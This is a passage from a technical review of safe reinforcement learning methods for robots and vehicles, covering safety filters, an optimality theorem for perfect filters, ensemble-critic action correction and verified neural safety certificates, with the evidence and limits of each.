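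With two side walls added, the layer had 312 inequalities, and all 10,000 episodes were still safe. Each decision took 0.82 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, well within the 20-millisecond control cycle. Training the main policy took about 14 hours.

These simulations use the same equations of motion as the layer, so they show that the method works when its model is right, but not how well it works with wind, worn motors or an error in the measured altitude. The paper leaves uncertain dynamics, constraints based on perception and tests on real hardware to future work. It also suggests replacing the equations with a differentiable simulator, but the inequalities would then be approximations and the theorem would not apply directly.

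### When filtering costs no reward

PS2-RL finds the best policy only among those its backup policy can certify. If the backup set is small, there may be a better safe policy that the backup policy can't certify. Oh and colleagues prove that this loss of performance disappears when the filter is as permissive as safety allows.

The safety requirement is that the probability of ever reaching a failure state is exactly zero. Let Ω be the largest safe control-invariant set. In a state in Ω, an action is safe if every possible next state is also in Ω. A *perfect filter* always returns a safe action and leaves the proposed action unchanged if it is already safe. Exact projection onto the set of safe actions meets both conditions if a nearest safe action exists.

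The theorem has three parts:

- Every training episode stays safe, whatever the policy proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges when the filter is part of the environment, if its usual conditions still hold.
- A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, and runs with the same filter afterwards, earns as much as the best safe policy.

The filter doesn't change the best value a safe policy can achieve in any state. The policy can propose any action, but the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions, the same ones the best safe policy chooses from without a filter.

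In Oh and colleagues' setting, the policy learns the value of its proposed actions after they have been filtered. Their findings are therefore consistent with those of Gros and colleagues, who found that projecting the action with the highest unconstrained value can give a poor result.

The comparison of values relies only on the fact that the filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones. Walter and colleagues' ray mask should therefore also preserve the best return whenever it can output every safe action, even though it changes proposals that are already safe.

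The theorem assumes that the filter is perfect, the system starts inside Ω, rewards are bounded, and neither the dynamics nor the filter changes over time. A filter that is too strict can reduce reward. If the drone's filter were designed for braking at only 3 metres per second squared, it would require 6 metres of stopping distance at full speed instead of 3, and the drone would have to fly more slowly near trees.

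The theorem also concerns the best policy that exists and does not cover how quickly training finds it. Markgraf and colleagues showed that action aliasing can still leave a neural network policy at a poor action.

### Testing the theorem with imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, using five random seeds. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a square. The car's observations have 40 or more dimensions, and nobody can compute a perfect filter for it, so the researchers first trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe.

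They built two filters from these. The first relies on the network's estimate. The second simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car almost comes to a stop without a violation.

The simulating filter had no violations in either task. The estimating filter had some, because of errors in the network, but fewer than an unfiltered policy or constrained policy optimisation. Both filtered policies had returns at least as high as these alternatives, and the simulating filter led to clearly higher returns on the circling task.

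The violation counts cover only the main policy's 100,000 or 150,000 training steps, not the 2 million steps used beforehand to train the fallback policy. The simulating filter also needs an accurate simulator whenever the car drives. Since neither filter was perfect, the experiment supports the practical method but does not test the theorem.

### Predicting a fall and correcting the action

Two methods from October 2026 fall between an unchecked cost critic and a constraint derived entirely from known equations. Ju and colleagues improve the learned critic, while Clement, Pierro and colleagues formally verify a learned safe set.

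Ju and colleagues' critic estimates whether the robot will stay upright for the next H steps. Falls become rare as the policy improves, so a critic trained mostly on recent data could become worse at predicting them. They therefore store unsafe examples separately and draw 80% of each training batch from them. They train five critics and average the more pessimistic predictions.

The correction resembles a barrier function. It limits how far the safety score may fall in one step. With the published settings and a score of 0.9, the next score must be at least 0.7. The layer approximates the critic as linear around the proposal, which gives the closed formula

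a* = â + g × (shortfall) / (g·g + σ²/λ).

Here g is the gradient of the score with respect to the action, the shortfall is how far the predicted score is below its limit, σ measures how much the five critics disagree, and λ is a fixed weight of 1,000. If the critics agree, σ is zero and the formula has the same form as Dalal and colleagues' correction for one linear constraint.

If they disagree, the layer corrects less. When σ is 0.5 and g = (0.3, 0.4), only 0.1% of the shortfall remains under the linear approximation. With a much flatter critic, where g = (0.009, 0.012), more than half remains. The smaller correction prevents extreme changes based on an unreliable slope, but it also relaxes the constraint when the robot may be in unfamiliar danger.

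The formula solves the small optimisation problem exactly, but Ju and colleagues do not prove that the robot stays upright. Their evidence comes from simulations of a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, under random pushes, disturbed actions and uneven ground. With the formula, the robot completed more episodes than it did with a standard policy or a policy with a learned barrier function, especially when disturbances were frequent.

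A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best, while 50 steps made the critic harder to train and often too cautious. However, the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, so it is unclear which value produced the main results.

The main version needs no model of the robot's motion at run time, because the critic takes the action as an input. Another version predicts the next state with a standard simulator. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the predicted safety score once dropped to about 0.5 while the real score stayed close to 1, and the layer made unnecessary corrections.

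### Verifying a learned safe set

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a network V whose value is zero or negative in states it classifies as safe. A verifier then checks two conditions across the whole state region under study:

- Every state with V ≤ 0 satisfies the safety limits.
- From every such state, a fixed backup controller leads to a next state that also has V ≤ 0.

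Together, these conditions make the states with V ≤ 0 a control-invariant set. The verifier uses mixed-integer linear programming, which can check networks built from ReLU functions exactly. If it finds a state that breaks a condition, training continues with that state as an example. Clement and colleagues speed this up by looking for whole regions of such states before they call the verifier.

At run time, a filter predicts the next state under the proposed action. If V is zero or negative in that state, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise, it uses the backup controller's action. Unlike Ju and colleagues' correction, the filter switches between two actions, so it provides no useful gradient for moving a rejected action towards safety.

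Clement and colleagues prove that the system stays safe forever if it starts in the certified set. They assume that the filter uses the true dynamics and that a second network, which the verifier uses to represent motion under the backup controller, is exact throughout the set.

The table shows how much of the feasible region the method certified. A state counts as feasible if the backup controller can run from it for 100 steps without a violation. The earlier method searches for individual violations with gradient steps. Each figure is an average over three runs.

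| System | State variables | Certified, earlier method | Certified, Clement and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Wheeled robot | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| Small racing car | 4 | none within 150 minutes | 61.6% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% |

The new method was faster on every system, taking between 2 and 33 minutes on average. But these systems are small, and on the cart-pole it left more than half of the feasible states uncertified. A filter that excludes so many safe states is far from the perfect filter in Oh and colleagues' theorem and may reduce reward.

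They then used the racing car's certificate in a more realistic simulator, with a steering delay of 0.11 seconds and disturbed measurements. The normal controller collided in all five runs and the backup controller in four. With the filter, the car completed all five without a collision. With so few runs, even a true collision rate of 45% would produce no collisions about one time in twenty.

The backup controller's collisions also show that the proof's conditions did not hold in this test, because under those conditions the backup controller alone would have kept the car safe. In the verified model, for example, the free corridor has a constant width, whereas obstacles change the width along a real track. The filter also braked whenever the predicted state lay outside the certified set. The proof does not cover this emergency measure, so the good result cannot be credited to the certificate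 alone. A real one-tenth-scale car later used the same certificate to pass six obstacles on an unfamiliar track.

Clement and colleagues suggest a safety margin to allow for errors in the network that models the backup controller. If the network's predicted next state is wrong by at most e, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the verifier could require V ≤ −Le at the predicted state instead of V ≤ 0. The true next state would still have V ≤ 0. This margin requires a proven bound on the network's error, and the stricter condition may shrink the certified set.
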